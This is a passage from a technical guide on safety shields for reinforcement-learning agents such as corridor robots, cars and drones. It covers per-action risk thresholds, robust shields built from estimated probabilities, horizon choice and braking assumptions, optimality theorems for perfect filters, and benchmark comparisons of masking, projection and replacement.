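A threshold of 1 per cent per action doesn't limit the risk of a whole trip to 1 per cent. Suppose the corridor robot can always return to a risk-free state but uses its full allowance at each of the 60 steps of a delivery. The probability of at least one violation is then

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45 per cent.

With a threshold of 0.001, it is still about 6 per cent. The shield evaluated each action correctly, because each would have been acceptable if the robot had then acted as safely as possible.

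*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that designers can't fully fix this. Ideally, a shield would keep the probability of a violation over the whole run within the threshold and never interfere with a policy that already does so. A shield can do both if the threshold is zero, but for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can.

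The proof uses a small example in which chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability, and on each side the robot can take a reckless action that always ends in a violation. The probability of a violation must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the reckless action on only one side satisfies this limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always ends in a violation. When the robot has gone left and proposes the reckless action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing it on both sides fails to enforce the limit.

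Heck and colleagues avoid the problem with a shield that starts by permitting only the safest actions and then works through a log of the agent's choices. It adds a choice to the permitted list only if the most dangerous policy the longer list allows would still stay within the risk limit. After permitting a risky choice in one situation, the shield may therefore have to refuse one in another. In one experiment, an unshielded delivery drone crashed in 24 per cent of runs, above the limit of 20 per cent.

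| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Permits only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed extra risk allowed at each step | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The shield with a fixed allowance per step had no effect here. In many other tests, it either had no effect or behaved like the strictest shield, which suggests that such an allowance will be hard to tune. The shields with a guarantee permitted two to three times as many actions as the strictest shield. They needed more memory, though never more than 500 megabytes, and still answered at least 700 queries per second. The largest model had about 87,000 states, and the shields were given all its exact probabilities.

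### When the probabilities are estimates

Outside a computer game, designers have to estimate probabilities from data. Suppose the corridor robot has braked ten times on a newly polished floor and never slipped. The obvious estimate is that it never will. But if n attempts have produced no slip, the upper end of a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

which is 31 per cent for ten attempts and about 0.4 per cent for a thousand. A shield that relies on the estimate of zero will let the robot drive at full speed across a floor on which it might slip almost a third of the time.

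Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from the intervals instead. For each state, they calculate

β(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′)

where P can be any set of probabilities that the data still allow, and β is 1 in an unsafe state. This is the calculation from model checking with an opponent added, who always picks the least favourable probabilities.

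Their shield also keeps a risk budget for the rest of the run. At each step, the agent must specify how it will divide the budget among the possible next states, and the shield checks that the worst-case average does not exceed the current budget. This avoids the problem with the left and right turns, because an agent that would take high risks on the left must assign the whole budget to that side in advance.

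In the experiments, agents with shields built from simple estimates earned high rewards but often broke the safety requirement when data were scarce. Agents with robust shields met the requirement every time, but they earned less until more data narrowed the intervals. With too little data, no robust shield could be built for one version of a Pac-Man game, because no policy was safe under the worst-case probabilities. The measured safety rates come from only 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, so the mathematical proof is better evidence than the measurements.

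The experiments used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, including the dangerous ones. Collecting these samples on a real robot would cause violations that should be counted in the break-even calculation.

### How far ahead to look

A shorter horizon can make a shield more permissive or stricter, depending on how the shield is built. In model checking with a finite horizon, the shield doesn't account for dangers beyond the horizon, so a short horizon makes it more permissive. A predictive filter has to find a complete route to a safe end state within the horizon, so a short horizon makes it stricter. For example, the corridor robot needs two half-second steps to stop from 1.2 metres per second. A filter with a one-step horizon would find no route to a standstill from that speed, so it would prevent the robot from reaching it.

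Looking further ahead takes more computing time, which Könighofer and colleagues measured in their two-player Snake game. Their online shield calculates risks during the game instead of analysing every state in advance. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each choice at the next crossing, allowing for all the moves the other snake might make. They timed 200 of these calculations for each horizon from 10 to 29 steps. Up to 17 steps, even the slowest took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds.

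The time to compute a shield online grew exponentially with the horizon. If the worst-case time keeps tripling every three steps, as it roughly did between 17 and 20 steps, a horizon of 30 takes about two minutes. This fits Könighofer and colleagues' statement that the worst cases near 30 steps take minutes. Computing a shield in advance can take even longer. They cite a comparable game for which an offline shield with a horizon of only 10 steps took about six hours.

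Their method can't guarantee that a calculation finishes in time, so they recommend it only where the agent can wait. A factory robot can usually wait between tasks, but a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres during a one-second calculation. They also advise choosing a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points, so that the agent doesn't reach a decision point where every choice is already dangerous.

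### What to assume about the brakes and about other people

The designer also has to decide how bad conditions might get. Suppose a car travels at v = 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and t = 0.5 seconds pass before the brakes take effect. With braking b, it needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2b)

If the shield assumes braking of 8 metres per second squared, as on a good dry road, the car needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres. If it assumes 5, for a wet road, the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

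Suppose the shield makes every car keep this distance from the car in front, and each car is 5 metres long. At 35 metres, each car takes up 40 metres of road, so a lane carries 20/40 × 3,600 = 1,800 vehicles an hour. At 50 metres, it carries about 1,309, or 27 per cent fewer. The lane loses this capacity even on dry days, and further training cannot recover it while the shield keeps the same assumption.

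The optimistic assumption can do much more harm when it is wrong. If the shield permits a gap of 35 metres but the road is wet, the car has 25 metres left when its brakes take effect. It hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2·5·25) ≈ 12 metres per second, or 44 kilometres an hour.

Assumptions about other drivers matter at least as much. A fixed gap of 50 metres allows for the car in front stopping instantly. If the designer assumes instead that this car can't brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, it will travel at least 25 metres before it stops, so the car behind needs a gap of only 25 metres, even with the wet-road assumption about its own braking.

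| Own braking | Car in front | Gap needed | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | Could stop instantly | 35 m | 1,800 |
| 5 m/s² | Could stop instantly | 50 m | 1,309 |
| 5 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² at most | 25 m | 2,400 |

The third row gives the highest throughput but doesn't protect against a car that crashes into a lorry and stops instantly. A shield that measures road grip could at least use 8 on dry days and 5 on wet ones, instead of always assuming the road is wet.

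For more complicated behaviour, the designer can assign probabilities to what others will do or assume the worst. Könighofer and colleagues use probabilities, which they say can come from knowledge of the field or from observing the other agents. Pranger and Könighofer tested the worst-case approach in a grid where the agent had to reach its goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The opponent followed a fixed route, but they designed the shield as if it would always make the most dangerous move. With a risk threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while an unshielded agent never learned to avoid it well. They explain that the shield let the agent learn the task without also having to learn by trial and error how to avoid the opponent. But in a hospital corridor, where people rarely try to collide with a robot, the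 same assumption would slow down most trips unnecessarily.

### Signs of a bad setting

If the shield often finds no permitted action, the threshold may be too low or the assumed disturbance too large, but the shield may also have been too permissive a few steps earlier. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, a shield that checks only one second ahead covers 20 metres of road. By the time an obstacle is within that range, the car can no longer stop and no action is safe. A longer horizon would solve this problem, whereas raising the threshold would only hide it. The team should log every use of the fallback controller, along with the ten or so steps before it.

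Constant intervention is normal early in training, because the policy is still poor. If it continues, the shield may be much stricter than the task allows. On a small slippery grid with a pit, Heck and colleagues found that the strictest shield permitted only 2 per cent of the actions of an agent trained purely for reward. The fallback can also be the cause. In work by Jin and colleagues, an agent stopped in front of an obstacle and kept proposing to drive into it. To find out which is the cause, a team can run a sample of the refused actions in a simulator. If hardly any lead to a violation even in bad conditions, the shield is too strict.

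Violations while the shield is on are the most serious sign, but their meaning depends on the guarantee. If the shield guarantees zero violations, a single one shows that the model is wrong, the software has a fault or the calculation finished too late. If it guarantees a violation in at most 1 per cent of runs, up to about ten can be expected in 1,000 runs, but 30 would be very unlikely by chance. A threshold per action gives no expected number of violations to compare with, which makes a faulty model harder to detect. Lowering the threshold is the usual response to unexpected violations, but it won't help much if the shield's model overestimates the brakes, because the shield will still assign almost no risk to the actions that cause the crashes.

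## Working out how much final performance a shield costs

A shielded policy can earn less reward than an unshielded one because avoiding violations takes time or effort, or because the shield forbids more than safety requires. A better shield can recover only the reward lost to unnecessary restrictions, so a team has to measure the two losses separately.

### Three routes to the ward

Suppose the corridor robot can reach the ward by three routes. The fast route earns 10 points per delivery, but the robot crashes on one trip in 100. The middle route earns 9 and is safe because the door it passes is always locked. The shield's model doesn't include the lock, so someone could step out at any moment in the model, and the shield blocks the route. The slow route earns 8, and the shield can verify that it is safe.

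Going from 10 to 9 is the price of requiring safety, which any robot that must never crash has to pay. Going from 9 to 8 is the price of an imperfect shield. If J_any is the best return of any policy, J_safe the best return of a policy that never causes a violation, and J_shield the best return the shield allows, then

J_any − J_shield = (J_any − J_safe) + (J_safe − J_shield) = 1 + 1.

If the shielded robot is compared with one that ignores crashes, the shield appears to lower the score by two points. In practice, designers usually penalise crashes. With a penalty of p, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.01p, which is less than 9 once p exceeds 100. An unshielded robot then learns to take the middle route, and the shield lowers the score by only one point. If the only choice is between the fast route without a shield and the slow route with one, the shield is worth having when a crash does more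 than 200 points of harm.

However, the unshielded learner has to crash to learn about the crashes, and until it does, the fast route looks one point better. It has a 37 per cent chance of making 100 trips on that route without a crash, and it needs about 300 trips for a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

J_safe is the wrong benchmark for a team that tolerates some crashes. If the hospital accepted one crash in 200 trips, the robot could alternate between the fast and middle routes and average 9.5, while a shield that forbids all risk would limit it to 9. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the same point about their budget example in PROSH, where a hard shield would block the costly action altogether and so miss the best policy. They prove that their shield avoids this loss, but only in deterministic environments, where an action always has the same result.

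### The optimality theorem

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, published in October 2025, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove that the price of an imperfect shield falls to zero if the shield is perfect. They define "perfect" precisely. Let A_safe(s) be the actions that are certain to keep the machine in the safe set from state s. A perfect filter φ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to carry out, so that

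φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a, and

φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

The filter therefore stops everything unsafe and changes nothing else. This is true only if it protects the largest possible safe set, not just part of that set.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment, as Alshiekh and colleagues did in 2017. When the agent proposes action a in state s, it observes the result of φ(s, a) and receives the reward r(s, φ(s, a)). The agent doesn't need to know that the filter exists; if it steers at a wall, it observes the car turning away.

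The theorem has three parts. First, the machine stays in the safe set during training, whatever the agent proposes. Second, an algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered one. Third, if a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, it also comes within ε of the best return any safe policy can achieve in the real environment, provided it is run through the same filter.

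The proof of the last part compares two equations. For an agent that may choose only safe actions, the best return V from state s satisfies

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state. For an agent that may propose anything to the filter, it satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

where s′ now follows from φ(s, a). As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions, since the filter never returns an unsafe one and the agent can obtain any safe one by proposing it. Both maxima are therefore over the same set. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal. A policy that runs behind the filter after training also does exactly what it did in the filtered environment, which means that its shortfall of ε doesn't grow.

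The comparison is with J_safe. In the three-route example, a perfect filter would permit the middle route, so the robot could earn 9, but no filter that prevents crashes would let it earn 10. Oh and colleagues call the trade-off between safety and performance a misconception. That is fair for a drop below 9, which a perfect filter would avoid, but requiring that the robot never crash still lowers the most it can earn from 10 to 9.

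The argument still holds if the shield blocks some safe actions, as long as it blocks every unsafe one and allows all the actions of at least one best safe policy. If the shield verified the middle route and refused twenty slower routes that were also safe, the robot would still earn 9. So the number of safe actions a shield blocks is a poor measure of how much it lowers final performance.

### What the theorem assumes

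| Assumption | What it means for the corridor robot |
|---|---|
| A perfect filter exists and never changes | The shield knows exactly which states are safe, including the effect of the locked door |
| Every training episode starts in the safe set | Nobody switches the robot on at full speed half a metre from a patient |
| The environment's probabilities and the rewards don't change over time | The brakes don't wear out, and the corridor doesn't get busier |
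| Rewards are bounded, and later rewards are discounted | No delivery earns an unlimited amount |
| The safe set is non-empty and closed, and the spaces and functions are measurable | Mostly technical conditions, though in some environments no state is safe |
| The algorithm's own conditions for convergence still hold behind the filter | The robot still explores enough of what the filter permits |
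| The same filter stays on after training | The hospital never removes the shield |

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy because the machines that most need reinforcement learning usually have too many dimensions for anyone to compute the exact safe set.

The condition on convergence is also hard to meet. Oh and colleagues give as examples tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for every state and action, and some related methods. Engineers who train neural networks usually have no proof of convergence, with or without a filter. The theorem concerns the return that the policy eventually reaches, so a filtered learner could take ten times as long to reach that return without contradicting the theorem.

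### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, using a simulated car with two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive round the edge of a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. They compared the methods after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, using five random seeds for each.

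They used two filters, both based on a learned fallback controller and a learned estimate of the safety margin. The value-based filter checked that estimate at each step and switched to the fallback if the proposed action looked unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps under the fallback, and allowed the action only if the simulated car slowed almost to a stop without a violation. This check therefore didn't depend on the estimated margin being right.

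The filtered task policies used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode and prevented any further reward. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a constrained learning method.

| Method | Goal | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | No violations; return about equal to plain SAC | No violations; highest return |
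| SAC with value-based filter | Some violations, but fewer than either baseline; return about equal to plain SAC | Some violations, but fewer than either baseline; return about equal to plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Second-most violations | Most violations |
| CPO | Most violations; much lower return, which caught up with longer training | Second-most violations; almost no return until trained for longer |

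The rollout-based filter also sped up learning considerably on Circle but hardly at all on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because Circle rewards speed close to a wall, so an unfiltered learner keeps hitting the wall, and the filter replaces these wasted attempts with useful ones. On Goal, the car can often drive straight to its target, so the filter has little to prevent.

An unfiltered car can take every action that a filtered car can, so its best possible return is at least as high. Plain SAC had the lower return on Circle, so it must have settled on a policy below its own best. This is good evidence that a filter can help an algorithm learn, but weaker evidence for the theorem, which is about the best possible returns. The experiments also provide little evidence of how much return is lost by requiring safety, because ending the episode at a violation already strongly discouraged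 violations in plain SAC's training.

The set-up favours the filters in two ways. A simulator can predict 100 steps ahead exactly, whereas predictions on a physical robot would contain errors. Oh and colleagues also tried several safety thresholds for the value-based filter and chose the one with the highest return and fewest violations, 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle. A team that had to choose its threshold before training would probably do somewhat worse.

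### Violations while learning the filter

The fallback controller and the margin estimate also came from reinforcement learning. According to the paper's appendix, Oh and colleagues trained the safety policy for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for the Goal task and 13 times that for Circle. They report violations only from training the task policies afterward, so the "zero" for the rollout-based filter excludes any violations that occurred while training the safety policy.

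If the car hit something once every 1,000 steps during that earlier training (an invented rate), it had 2,000 collisions before the count began. If that training took place on hardware, the break-even calculation should include these collisions, which might well outnumber the violations that the filter later prevented. A team can train the filter in simulation and then transfer it to the robot, but the robot's safety then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

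Computing a learned filter is more worthwhile if several tasks can share it. Oh and colleagues point out that the filter needs to be computed only once, as long as the machine's dynamics and the list of failures stay the same. A warehouse robot that learns ten jobs in the same building could use one filter for all ten. The Goal and Circle tasks, however, had different obstacles and sensor readings, so even these two couldn't share a filter.

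*FAITH* (2026) describes a system that trains the filter and the task policy together. It learns the filter, a fallback controller and an estimate of future safety from stored experience, and trains the task policy only on the task reward. This avoids a separate training phase, but the filter presumably protects the robot least early in training, when the task policy is also at its worst.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents Revel, a system that improves a shield during training without causing violations. Revel starts with a simple shield built by hand. It then repeatedly creates a new shield that imitates the current neural network as closely as possible, and uses the new shield only after proving that it is safe. The proof relies on a worst-case model of the environment that the designer must supply.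 Updating the shield also takes a lot of computing. Excluding two benchmarks with simple safety rules, it took up 87 per cent of training time.

### The case that shielding costs performance

Oh and colleagues trace the common view that shielding limits performance to several earlier papers. Of these, the one by Anderson and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with an optimistic reading of the theorem.

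In ten simulated control problems, Anderson and colleagues compared Revel with a version that kept its original shield throughout. Revel performed better on four, two of them by a wide margin. In the cruise-control problem, a car had to follow another as closely as possible. The car with the fixed shield slowed down first, while Revel's car closed the gap faster and still avoided a crash. The fixed shield could guarantee safety only in the states its simple controller could handle, and it never let the learner leave them. This is the loss from 9 to 8, and the theorem doesn't show that it was unnecessary, because a shield like this doesn't meet the definition of a perfect filter.

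Anderson and colleagues' results also give some support to the view that a shield need not reduce final performance. Revel's shield became more permissive during training and avoided all violations, usually with little or no loss of performance. Revel matched or beat the performance of DDPG, an ordinary algorithm with a penalty for violations, on seven of the ten problems. DDPG and CPO each committed violations on eight of the ten, and CPO averaged 8,526 violations per run on a noisy road-following problem.

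Two of the other papers deal mainly with a third loss, which occurs when a learner fails to find the best policy its shield permits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) studies shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a car is about to drive straight into a pillar. It could safely steer 8 degrees right, for a return of 20, or 10 degrees left, for a return of 26. The shield steers it right because that is the smaller change, so the car's return is 6 lower than it would have been with the left turn, which the shield also permits.

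In Gros and colleagues' setting, the algorithm learns the value of safe actions only, so its estimate for the unsafe action "straight ahead" is a guess. If the guess is too high, the algorithm will keep proposing that action. Gros and colleagues correct this by having it choose the highest-rated safe action. They don't investigate how much final performance is lost, and say that it depends on the problem.

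In the filtered environment of Oh and colleagues, the car would learn that proposing "straight ahead" earns 20 and proposing 10 degrees left earns 26, so it would start proposing the left turn. The theorem therefore resolves this objection, provided the algorithm records the proposed action with the reward that followed. Gros and colleagues had already derived a very similar correction for policies that choose actions at random. They explain how to avoid a loss of performance, so citing their paper as evidence that the loss is unavoidable is a little odd.

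Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, criticise shields that make the policy choose again until it picks a safe action. Suppose the corridor robot picks "speed up" with probability 0.8 and "hold speed" and "brake" with probability 0.1 each. If the shield rejects "speed up", the robot carries out each of the other two with probability 0.5. The learning algorithm still adjusts the policy as if each had probability 0.1, and this mismatch can prevent it from finding the best policy even when the shield's safety information is perfect.

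The theorem doesn't cover this kind of shield because it assumes a fixed rule for turning each proposal into an action. Under repeated choice, the replacement depends on the current policy and changes as the policy learns. To fix this, Yang and colleagues calculate the action probabilities after shielding and train on those. They prove that this version converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect.

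They compared the two kinds of shield in two grid games and a car-racing game, training for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. With perfect sensors, learners using their shield earned 4.8 per cent more reward than those using the rejecting shield and 0.5 per cent more than unshielded learners. This suggests that the rejecting shield lowered reward by about 4 per cent compared with no shield. Learners using their shield also committed about half as many violations as unshielded learners.

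In car racing, the rejecting shield led to 18 per cent more violations than no shield. Its sensors detected the grass beside the track but didn't capture the car's inertia, so the shield could approve actions that made the car slide off the track. Theorems about perfect filters don't apply to a shield with this kind of gap in its model.

A longer horizon improved both safety and performance in Yang and colleagues' version of Pac-Man. When the shield looked three steps ahead instead of one, normalised return rose from 0.81 to 0.86 and normalised violations fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Evaluating the shield took 0.66 seconds with three steps and 27 seconds with four. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which builds on this method, adds that rules covering several steps may be cumbersome to write exactly.

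### Work from 2026

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) proves a similar result about perfect filters for two robots competing in a game where one's gain is the other's loss. If both robots have perfect filters and neither can do better by changing its own strategy in the filtered game, then neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. This protects a robot from being exploited by an opponent that also avoids violations, but not necessarily by one that is willing to crash.

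*FAITH* contains a lemma like that of Oh and colleagues and says plainly that it doesn't guarantee anything about the finished controller, because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one. For imperfect filters, engineers would like an upper limit on the loss. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) derives one:

J(filtered) ≥ J(unfiltered) − √2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)²

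Here ε is the most that any single action can differ in value from the policy's average, and δ is the most that the filter can change the policy's action probabilities in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the permitted loss is about 1,400 points. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so this limit is too loose to be useful. It is even looser when the filter intervenes firmly. If the policy would brake with a probability of 5 per cent and the filter forces it to brake, δ is at least 3 and the limit rises to about 24,000.

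The inequality also compares against the unfiltered policy, so it combines the performance lost to the safety requirement with the performance lost to the filter itself. It gives no information about how well a policy could perform if it trained behind the filter from the start.

The bound that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove for their robust shields is more useful, because it compares the shield with the best policy that meets the safety requirement. If no reward is larger than Z in size, and the environment's randomness satisfies a technical condition, the loss is at most

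2Z · ε / (1 − γ).

The distance between the worst and best conceivable returns is 2Z/(1 − γ), and ε (unrelated to the previous ε) is the fraction of that range by which the shield might reduce the return. One part of ε is e/(e + m), where e is the numerical error in the calculated risks and m is the gap between the permitted risk and the lowest calculated risk. With e = 0.001 and m = 0.099, this part is 1 per cent. If m is also 0.001, it is 50 per cent. A team that permits only slightly more than the lowest achievable risk therefore gets almost no assurance about performance.

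### Estimating the loss for a particular machine

General bounds are so loose that a team will usually learn more from a few training runs in simulation. It can first train an unshielded policy with a heavy crash penalty and check that it almost never crashes. This gives a rough value for J_safe, which is 9 in the three-route example. The team can then run that policy with the shield on and record where the shield intervenes. If the shield keeps stopping a careful robot at the locked door, the shield's model of the door is lowering performance.

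The next step is to correct the model and retrain the robot with the new shield. A rise from 8 to 9 without any violations would confirm that the old shield was too strict. If the robot still earns 8 with the middle route now permitted, the learning algorithm is the more likely cause, and loosening the shield further would only add risk.

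## Connecting the shield to the learning algorithm

The way a shield is connected to a learner can keep the learner from finding the best policy the shield permits. The designer has to decide what the machine does when the agent proposes an unsafe action, and whether the learning algorithm records the proposed action or the one the machine carried out.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort shields by how they change an action. As before, A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, here meaning those the shield classifies as safe.

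In replacement, the machine carries out

a if a is in A_safe(s), and ψ(s) otherwise,

where ψ is a rule that supplies a safe action regardless of what the agent proposed. It can be a fallback controller or a random draw from A_safe(s).

In projection, the machine carries out the nearest safe action, which is the a′ that

minimises |a′ − a|² subject to a′ being in A_safe(s).

Masking restricts the policy's choice beforehand. If the agent chooses from a list, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others:

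π_mask(a | s) = π(a | s) / (total probability of the safe actions).

If actions are continuous, the simplest mask shrinks the whole range of actions to fit the safe range:

a′ = (a − min A) · (width of A_safe) / (width of A) + min A_safe.

Suppose a car's steering command runs from −1 to 1, only −0.4 to 0.4 is safe at its current speed, and the agent proposes 0.9. Masking gives 1.9 × 0.8/2 − 0.4 = 0.36. Projection gives 0.4. Replacement gives 0 if the fallback controller steers straight ahead. Masking also changes proposals that were already safe; for example, 0.3 becomes 0.12.

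The methods differ more in which actions the car tries over many steps. The table compares an untrained policy, which proposes every value equally often, with a later policy that has settled on values between 0.8 and 1.

| Method | Untrained policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Evenly spread from −0.4 to 0.4 | Evenly spread from 0.32 to 0.4 |
| Projection | 30% at exactly −0.4, 30% at exactly 0.4, the rest evenly between | Always 0.4 |
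| Replacement by the fallback | 60% at 0, the rest evenly spread | Always 0 |
| Replacement at random | Evenly spread from −0.4 to 0.4 | Evenly spread from −0.4 to 0.4 |

Masking preserves the spread of the agent's actions on a smaller scale. Random replacement keeps the agent exploring even after its policy has settled, which helps early in training but hinders it later. Projection concentrates actions on the boundary of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often makes the set of safe actions small at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with very few safe options.

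The methods also need different information. A fallback controller needs to supply only one safe action. A mask for a list of actions has to check every action, and if it can verify only a few as safe, the agent has too little to explore. Projection solves an optimisation problem at each step. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes made this problem unsolvable, so a projecting shield also needs a fallback.

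### What the learner records

A learning algorithm works from records of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When the shield corrects an action, the record could contain either the proposed action or the corrected one. Suppose projection changes the action from 0.9 to 0.4 and the car earns a reward of 2. A common correction penalty is a weight w times the squared distance between the two actions, here w × 0.5² = 0.25w.

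| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Own action | 0.9 | 2 |
| Own action with a correction penalty | 0.9 | 2 − 0.25w |
| Executed action | 0.4 | 2 |
| Both | 0.9 in one record, 0.4 in another | 2 − 0.25w and 2 |

An on-policy algorithm such as PPO learns only from actions that the current policy chose, so it should store the agent's own action, with or without a penalty. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.9 and standard deviation σ = 0.1. The basic update shifts the mean in proportion to

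(a − μ) / σ²

multiplied by how much better than expected the action turned out. A typical draw, one standard deviation from the mean, gives 10 or −10. The executed action, 0.4, gives −50. If the result was worse than expected, the algorithm makes a large shift away from 0.4, which takes the policy further into the unsafe range.

Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. They include SAC, deep Q-learning (DQN), which chooses from a list of actions, and TD3, whose deterministic policy gives one action for each state instead of probabilities. Storing 0.4 works for these algorithms because the record then correctly describes what 0.4 leads to. The drawback is that no record contains 0.9, which leads to the guesswork that Gros and colleagues had to correct.

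*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the executed action, without distinguishing between kinds of algorithm. The advice is reasonable for off-policy learning but looks poor for PPO.

When a mask removes unsafe actions from a list, the proposed and executed actions are the same, and the choice of record disappears. A masked DQN needs one other change. When it estimates what a state is worth, it must look only at safe next actions:

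r + γ · max over safe a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where Q is the estimated return of an action in a state. Otherwise, a wild guess of 50 for an action that the mask never allows would raise the estimated value of every action leading to that state.

### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods and records on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, it had to keep a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. They used TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one that chose from a list of actions. Every shield used the same safe set. They trained each combination ten times, for 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor, then tested the trained policies for 30 episodes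 with the shield on. The correction penalty was a constant, not a squared distance.

On the pendulum, nearly all combinations performed similarly, with returns between −0.06 and −0.15 (closer to zero is better) and few or no interventions. The clear exceptions were the two versions of PPO with projection and the executed-action record. The continuous version scored −1.14, and the shield altered 76 per cent of its actions. The other scored −0.52, with 28 per cent altered.

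The quadrotor results differed much more. Each cell gives the return, then the share of actions that the shield altered.

| Method and record | PPO, continuous | PPO, list | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, own action | −0.31, 47% | −0.34, 46% | −0.25, 26% | −0.20, 52% |
| Projection, own with penalty | −0.33, 44% | −0.24, 2% | −0.22, 26% | −0.19, 49% |
| Projection, executed action | −0.44, 68% | −0.44, 74% | −0.21, 28% | −0.19, 49% |
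| Projection, both | −0.39, 57% | −0.35, 16% | −0.21, 28% | −0.20, 49% |
| Random replacement, own action | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% | −0.15, 5% |
| Random replacement, own with penalty | −0.28, 10% | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% | −0.15, 5% |
| Random replacement, executed action | −0.43, 86% | −0.42, 82% | −0.18, 7% | −0.15, 5% |
| Random replacement, both | −0.36, 41% | −0.38, 32% | −0.21, 6% | −0.16, 5% |
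| Fallback, own action | −0.27, 27% | −0.34, 41% | −0.26, 5% | −0.21, 17% |
| Fallback, own with penalty | −0.31, 8% | −0.19, 1% | −0.20, 5% | −0.17, 4% |

With DQN, every form of projection and replacement scored between −0.05 and −0.09. Masking's scores varied widely between algorithms. It scored −0.16 with TD3, better than every score in the table's TD3 column, but −0.43 with continuous PPO, about −0.25 with the list version and −0.15 with DQN. Masking's intervention rate measures the size of the safe range, so it isn't comparable with the percentages in the table.

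No shielded policy caused a violation in these tests. Without a shield, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC scored between −0.86 and −0.90 and had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent. The list version of PPO scored −0.11 without a shield and had no violations in the test episodes, so shielding did not improve its final performance.

If the learner stores its own action, random replacement averages −0.18 over the five algorithms, projection −0.24 and the fallback −0.23. Adding a penalty improves these averages to −0.16, −0.21 and −0.19 respectively, and cuts the share of altered actions from 8 to 6 per cent for random replacement, from 37 to 24 per cent for projection and from 20 to 4 per cent for the fallback. These averages support the paper's conclusion that replacement did best and that penalties helped.

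Which action was stored mattered most for PPO. When the executed action was stored, both versions scored between −0.42 and −0.44, and the shield altered at least two thirds of their actions. Krasowski and colleagues report that storing the executed action helped projection during training and hurt replacement. In the quadrotor tests, it improved projection slightly with TD3, SAC and DQN but made projection much worse with PPO.

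The ranking of the methods is less certain. With continuous PPO and a penalty, random replacement beat projection by 0.05, but the standard deviation for random replacement was 0.12. Both tasks also reward staying near a safe resting point, so the actions that earn reward are mostly safe ones. A car rewarded for speed has more incentive to approach the safety boundary. Other results that Krasowski and colleagues cite are also mixed. In an energy-management problem, a fallback led to better performance than random replacement, and in a cruise-control study, masking converged slightly faster than projection.

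### Masks for continuous actions

The erratic results for masking may be partly due to the simple mask used in the benchmark, which can allow only a range with the same centre as the full range. If the safe steering commands ran from −0.1 to 0.7, this mask could allow only those from −0.1 to 0.1, a quarter of the safe range.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, replaced it with three masks for convex safe sets, meaning sets without dents or holes. The ray mask measures distances from the centre c of the safe set:

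a′ = c + (distance to the edge of the safe set / distance to the edge of all actions) · (a − c)

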